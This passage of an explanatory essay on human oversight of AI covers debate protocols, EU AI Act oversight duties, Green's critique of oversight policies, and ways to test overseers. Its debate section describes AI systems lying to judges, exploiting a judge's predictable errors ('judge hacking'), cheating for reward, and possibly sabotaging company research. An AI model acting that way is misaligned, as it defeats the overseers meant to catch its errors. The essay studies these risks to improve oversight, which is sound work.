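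Whether such accuracy is enough depends on how the developer uses it. As in the off-switch game, oversight makes things worse if the overseer errs more often than the system. A user who judges debates with 84% accuracy would do better to accept every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which it was difficult to help people judge a mostly correct AI system well. In training, by contrast, a developer could benefit from a judge who is right only 60% of the time, because honest answers would still win more often than dishonest ones. This holds only if the debaters cannot learn when the judge will be wrong.

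### A safety case that depends on the judge

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, drafted one for an AI system trained by debate, to find out what developers would have to show. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. Their argument needs four claims:

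- Training has made the system good at debate.
- A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The system will not become much less honest while the company uses it.
- The company can tolerate some errors in the system's work.

The human judge matters most to the claim that skill at debate goes with honesty, because that claim fails if judges reward lies. The company can tolerate some errors, so the judge does not have to be right every time, but it matters how her errors are distributed. If she misjudges a random 5% of questions, a liar wins about 5% of the time. But if she always misjudges the same recognisable 5%, a liar can steer each debate toward one of those questions and win far more often.

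Researchers call exploiting a judge's weaknesses *judge hacking*. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training made AI systems better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the AI model that judged them. Another experiment that year found some evidence in favour of debate training, which reduced the tendency to earn rewards by cheating compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

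Buhl and colleagues concede that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI safety cases in general because they tend to justify a finished system instead of tracking hazards throughout its life. For debate, tracking hazards would mean retesting the judges whenever the debaters improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports such retesting by citing a study of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

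Some newer protocols are designed to rely on weaker assumptions. In *prover–estimator debate*, which researchers at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute proposed in 2025, the honest side no longer has to locate a flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into steps, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each step is to be right. The prover must then choose a step whose estimate it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues there. In the 100-step argument with one false step, an honest estimator could put every step at 99%. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the flaw is cannot choose a step for which 99% is reliably too low.

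The protocol can make an honest prover's argument look weaker than it is. If a dishonest estimator gives each step of a sound 100-step argument a 99% chance of being right, and the conclusion needs every step, the argument appears to have only a 37% chance of being right. The guarantee therefore covers only arguments whose conclusions do not depend on such small differences in the estimates for each step. The honest side needs to know less, but the judge must still be right about the step where the debate ends.

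Using several judges would address her errors more directly. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote is right about 75% of the time. If they are each right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 25%. In Carro and colleagues' data, group votes went from 43.1% correct before a debate to 62.5% after it, and letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. As with paired overseers, a shared blind spot would remove much of the benefit, so a developer would need judges who make different mistakes.

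### Persuasion with and without an opponent

In June 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere released evidence that AI systems persuade people better than skilled humans do (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Participants discussed British policy questions by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The AI systems moved participants' attitudes by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and the debaters moved them by 8.3.

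Most of the difference seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

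This is discouraging evidence about one-sided advice. A user who asks a single AI system whether its own work is sound is in much the same position as these participants, and Carro and colleagues found that people with a single adviser did not become more accurate. Attitudes mostly drifted back within 5 to 10 months, but that is too late for an overseer who approves a dangerous action within minutes.

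The experiment is weaker evidence against debate. No opponent argued against the AI system, and the policy questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not show whether true positions were easier to defend. If both sides in a debate are equally persuasive, their skill may largely cancel out. A debate can also limit both sides to the same number of words, which removes the advantage of volume. Khan and colleagues found that making AI debaters more persuasive led judges to the right answer more often, though these judges could rely on quotations from the story.

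The finding that people cannot tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones is still a problem for debate, because an honest opponent needs words to expose a false claim. If a liar can make five claims in the space the opponent needs to refute one, equal word limits favour the liar unless the judge responds to one exposed falsehood by distrusting everything else the liar said. A protocol that makes both sides focus on one disputed claim, as Barnes and colleagues' did, should reduce this advantage.

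Hackenburg and colleagues' results also weaken the case for relying on all-human trials. World-champion debaters were less persuasive than AI systems even after practice and coaching, so a judge who is not fooled by the best human liars may still be fooled by an AI system. Developers now have AI systems that can debate in ordinary language, and could test human judges by having a dishonest AI system debate an honest one on questions whose answers the researchers know.

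## Legal duties to appoint an overseer, and tests of whether the role works

The EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of every system it classes as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants. Companies that sell such software in the EU will have less choice than a developer of AI debate, who can look for another method if they doubt that human judges can tell an honest debater from a liar. Laws that require oversight seldom require evidence that people can perform it.

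### What the AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 sets out the provider's duties. Under the current text, available in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in, where this is technically feasible, or describe them for the deployer to carry out. It must also enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

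- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Understanding and interpreting correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, while overriding and stopping correspond to what they call causal power. None of the five abilities on the list concerns what the overseer wants, so a bank clerk could have all of them and still accept an unfair recommendation because it makes money for the bank.

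The item on automation bias requires the provider only to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, not to show that they resist it. A warning in the manual might be enough. In an experiment with crews by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, teaching people about the bias only partly protected them from it.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. A recital (an introductory passage that guides interpretation), quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. How much the second check adds depends on how strictly courts read "separately", since crews who saw the same display made the same mistakes as individuals. If EU or national lawmakers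 consider two checks disproportionate, they can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The deployer remains free to organise its staff, and the text sets no limit on how many cases one person may review in an hour. The article doesn't mention time for review, though a regulator could read "support" as including enough of it.

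Some deployers seem to treat appointing an overseer as sufficient. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies point to an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. A chart shows that the post exists, but the post would also exist if the oversight were only nominal.

### Dates and standards

These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

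Legislators wanted the necessary standards to be in place before the duties began, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that the European Commission originally proposed starting the duties once standards were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The final law sets fixed dates, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late.

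A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, so whoever writes the standard will largely decide what "effectively overseen" means. The standard could require a stop button and a manual, which most providers would then supply, or it could require them to measure a detection rate. National regulators have also begun to issue guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

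The Act requires providers to test that their systems meet its requirements, including those on oversight, but it doesn't specify a trial with people. While the Act was still a proposal, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that the assessment before a system goes on sale should include randomised trials of oversight. Its author had found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The piece also argued that if people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in that form. The final text includes neither proposal.

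### A survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law (GDPR) does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to disagree with an algorithm. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none of them defines the word precisely.

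Green found the documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, so they illustrate the kinds of duty that exist, but the counts don't measure how common each kind is. Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion concern risk scores used by American courts and one county's child-protection service.

His case against the policies runs as follows:

1. Governments accept an algorithm they would otherwise consider too risky, on condition that a person oversees it.
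2. People cannot reliably provide this oversight.
3. The condition therefore does little to reduce the risk.
4. It does reassure the public, and it moves the blame from the agency's leaders to front-line staff.
5. It therefore protects faulty algorithms from the question of whether anyone should use them at all.

A 2016 Wisconsin case supports the claim that governments make human oversight a condition of using algorithms. The state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the disputed sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it. The EU's AI Act is a weaker example of oversight as a condition, because human oversight is one of several requirements.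 Article 14 gives it particular importance for risks that remain after a provider has met the others.

There is good evidence that people often do the task badly, but the claim that they cannot do it is too strong. Police in London believed facial-recognition matches about three times as often as the matches were right. American judges often detained people whom an algorithm had recommended for release, and they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The racial gap is hard to defend, but the extra detentions are harder to judge because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

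Some overseers do better. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault gave child-welfare staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. Unlike a screener who sees only a match on a screen, they could compare each score with the caller's account and the family's records.

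In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the system and to hurt when the system was better. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to outperform their staff, so the second case is likely to apply to them. The experiments support assuming by default that oversight will not improve decisions, but this is only an average, and an agency could show that its own case is different.

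The claim about legitimacy rests mostly on what officials have said in their own defence. When police in Detroit arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief also blamed the investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong about 96% of the time. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision but, when critics objected, described it as a "second opinion" for staff to review. These cases show that agencies use overseers to deflect criticism, but Green's conclusion also requires that the agencies would have given up the algorithms if they had had no overseer to point to, which the cases don't show.

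### Evidence before adoption

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision, and show by experiment that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The experiments would start with members of the public, who are easier to recruit, then move to the officials who would do the job. The agency would publish its case and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. He suggests that cities model the procedure on that of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

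Such a rule would make agencies test whether overseers will do what agencies now simply assign them as a duty. It could also delay a useful algorithm while biased officials go on deciding without it. The council is also an overseer, so its members must understand the evidence, be free to refuse, and want to refuse when they should. Green offers no test of whether they meet these conditions.

### Repairing the role

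Others put more effort into improving the overseer's job. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which also discusses the Polish job centres and Ofqual's grades, lists 12 flawed assumptions about automated systems, the people who oversee them and how the two work together. One is that a system will hand over control when it meets a case it can't handle. But the system may not detect such a case, or may have no way to hand it over. Another is that overseers know what to do. In Spain's Basque Country, judges and police reportedly lacked the training to interpret scores from a program that rates the risk of serious violence by a partner.

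A third assumption is that a decision is not automated if a person makes it. Police officers in Durham, England, made the final decision about suspects but frequently followed the recommendation of a program that predicted reoffending. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the decisions are automated and to arrange effective oversight. The EDPS states that it isn't interpreting the law, but if regulators adopted this presumption, an agency could no longer avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve".

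EDPS also recommends giving overseers enough time, training them on examples of the system's failures, and having them record their own judgement before they see the system's. These remedies change how each case is decided, and some research supports them. Other recommendations mostly restate the duty, such as the one that the operator should have fitting intentions. EDPS recommends explanations too, and acknowledges that this is in tension with its own list of flawed assumptions, which includes the belief that explanations improve oversight.

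EDPS and Green disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Green accepts that better design can improve oversight to some extent, and EDPS accepts that oversight cannot make up for a defective system. EDPS cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments that busy doctors were supposed to catch. EDPS's source for this example is a blog post.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting an oversight role. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, its users and the rules they work under. It then describes the overseers and their authority, equipment and place in the organisation. Finally, it records how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. It repeats these steps for people who check single outputs, those who look for problems across many outputs, and those who enforce laws and contracts. A hospital, for example, would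 have to write down who can suspend a diagnostic tool and how that person would learn that the tool was getting worse.

Trials of the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis exposed gaps, such as the unclear division of responsibility between two overseers in the hiring case. The trials tested whether people could complete the template, not whether oversight improved afterwards. People completing it enter the outcomes of oversight, such as a lower error rate, but a hospital could easily enter the rate it hopes for. An extra column for the evidence behind each entry would make this harder to hide.

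### Simulations and comparisons

The most direct way to test an oversight role is to give the people who will hold it a realistic simulation and count the faults they catch. A useful simulation includes the usual workload and mixes a few faults with many sound outputs. It also simulates the underlying fault so that all its symptoms appear, which Boeing's tests of pilots did not do. The organisation should repeat the test after some months, because overseers' behaviour changes as they use the system.

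A detection rate alone doesn't show that the overseer helps, because it leaves out the correct decisions the overseer reverses. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. The overseer corrects 40 of these but also reverses 50 of the 900 that were right. That leaves 60 + 50 = 110 wrong decisions, ten more than if nobody had checked.

She may still be worth employing. If a missed fault does five times as much harm as a needless reversal, her work lowers the total harm from 500 units to 350. As in the off-switch game, whether she helps depends on the system's error rate as well as her own. Suppose the system gets a share e of decisions wrong, and she corrects a share h of those and reverses a share f of the right ones. If a missed fault is R times as bad as a needless reversal, she reduces harm when

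R × e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad (R = 1) and the overseer corrects 40% of wrong decisions. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, she helps as long as she reverses fewer than 4.4% of right decisions. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit is 0.4%. An overseer who helps at first can therefore start to do harm when the provider improves the system, even if her behaviour stays the same. The organisation should set R before the test, since afterwards it could pick a value that suits the result.

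An organisation can compare cases with and without an overseer by randomly deciding which ones the overseer sees. Where leaving a case unchecked would be dangerous, it can instead use past cases whose correct answer is now known.

### Planted faults

People in a simulation know that someone is watching, so they may try harder than usual. Planting faults in their everyday work avoids this. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage at unpredictable moments and then tells the screener whether she found them.

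EDPS presents this as a way to keep screeners attentive but reports no measured effect. In the laboratory, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised both detection and false alarms, which suggests people became more willing to report a target rather than better at recognising one. Airports may welcome that change, because missing a bomb is far worse than opening a harmless bag.

The planted images may also be too few to make targets seem common. If one bag in 1,000 contained a real threat, adding 20 planted threats would raise the share to about 2%, and observers in the luggage experiments still missed many targets at that rate. Any benefit would then have to come mainly from the feedback.

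Planted faults are more clearly useful for measuring performance. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Records of confiscated items could not have revealed this, because they contain only what screeners found. (Some of the attempts tested body searches, so the result doesn't show how well the projected images work.)

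An overseer's score is unreliable unless she has been tested on many planted faults. If she catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate is about 56% to 94%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 planted faults. An organisation can collect that many across a team, but ranking individuals on 20 each would mostly reflect luck. Planted faults also cover only problems that somebody has thought of, and someone has to remove them before they do harm, for example before a false debt notice planted in a benefits office reaches a claimant.

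### Records of overrides

Most organisations already record how often overseers override the system, which takes less effort than planting faults. Some of the guidance Green surveyed warns that regulators should treat a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. According to the EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed the program's assessment in 95% of cases.

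The override rate mixes two kinds of decision. In the notation above, it equals e × h + (1 − e) × f, so many combinations give the same figure. Three invented police forces could all override their program in 5% of cases:

| Scores that are wrong | Wrong scores the officers correct | Right scores they change | Override rate | Wrong scores after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | All | None | 5% | 0% |
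| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | 5% | 29% |

Officers in the first force are perfect. Officers in the second change scores at random and do more harm than good. Officers in the third correct some of a bad program's errors but leave most in place. A low override rate can also mean that overseers are afraid to disagree, or that they change the inputs instead of the result, as some advisers did in the Polish job centres.

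To test whether oversight works, the organisation has to find out which decisions were right, for example by having independent experts review a random sample of accepted and overridden cases. A minimum override rate would not be enough, because overseers could meet it by changing scores that were right. Some outcomes also take years to learn. COMPAS predicts arrests over the following two years, so a deployer that kept its logs for only the six months required by Article 26 would delete them before it knew whether the score or the overseer had been right.

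Override records are more useful for showing patterns. If officials override an algorithm more harshly for one ethnic group than for another with the same scores, their employer has reason to investigate even before it knows which decisions were wrong.

### When a machine or a narrower system would do better

If tests show that the overseer adds nothing, the organisation can improve the role, replace it with another check or stop using the system. Green bases the choice on how much individual judgement a decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. He calls an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed open and rigorous tests, which should be stricter when mistakes do more harm.

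| | Little need for discretion | Much need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not trustworthy | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| Algorithm trustworthy | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

In the lower-left case, he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse.

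An automated check can examine every output and does not get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than the paid testers did. But relying on such a check means assuming that software, rather than a person, will catch the problem, and that assumption also needs testing. The check may miss the same problems as the system it monitors, particularly if the same developer built both. It may also lack knowledge that a person would have, such as Petrov's idea of what a real missile attack would look like.

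Limiting what a system can do removes the need to assume that its overseer will be attentive. A coding agent without access to the customer database cannot delete it, even if the programmer approving its commands is tired. But the limits make the agent less useful, and the developer has to know in advance which abilities are dangerous. Where these drawbacks are acceptable, limiting the system is usually a better safeguard than appointing an overseer. In the EU, a high-risk system still needs an overseer, but Article 14 of the AI Act ties oversight measures to the system's risks, so a more limited system could justify lighter oversight.

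### Reasons to keep a person anyway

Some people would keep a human decision-maker even where she doesn't make decisions more accurate, partly for the sake of dignity. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. These reactions are a weak basis for policy, because they may fade as people get used to algorithms, and a clerk who only reads out the computer's answer might be enough to satisfy people.

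A stronger argument for human oversight is that a person can consider reasons a form leaves out. Suppose a woman loses a benefit for missing an appointment, and explains that she was with her dying father. An official can treat this as a reason to make an exception, but only if the official has the power to change the result. The argument therefore doesn't support appointing an overseer who lacks that power.

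That power does harm if the official often uses it badly. In the earlier example, checking raised the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 110 per 1,000. Many would accept those ten extra errors to have a human decide prison sentences, but not parking permits. An agency can sometimes reduce the harm by having an official listen, add missing facts to the record and run the program again, though this doesn't help someone who objects to the rule the program applies.

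Appeals are another reason, and they make the overseer's task easier. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. If 30% of the people wrongly treated appeal, and 1% of everyone else does, the overseer receives about 16 appeals, of which six are justified. More than a third of the cases she reviews are then wrong, compared with one in 50 of all decisions, and the person appealing has usually told her where to look.

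But 14 of the 20 wrong decisions never reach her. Twelve of the policies in Green's survey let people ask for human intervention after an automated decision. Green objects that this relies on people who have already been harmed to appeal, and many of them lack the knowledge or means to do so. An agency that relies on appeals should therefore also review a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed.

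Accountability is a weaker reason to keep a person at the end of the process. Somebody should answer for a harmful decision, but a clerk who approves hundreds of results a day did not choose the algorithm, set her workload or decide how many errors were acceptable. The head of the agency made those choices, and could be required to accept responsibility in writing each year for the system's measured error rate. The clerk can fairly answer for cases in which she had the time, information and authority to decide differently.
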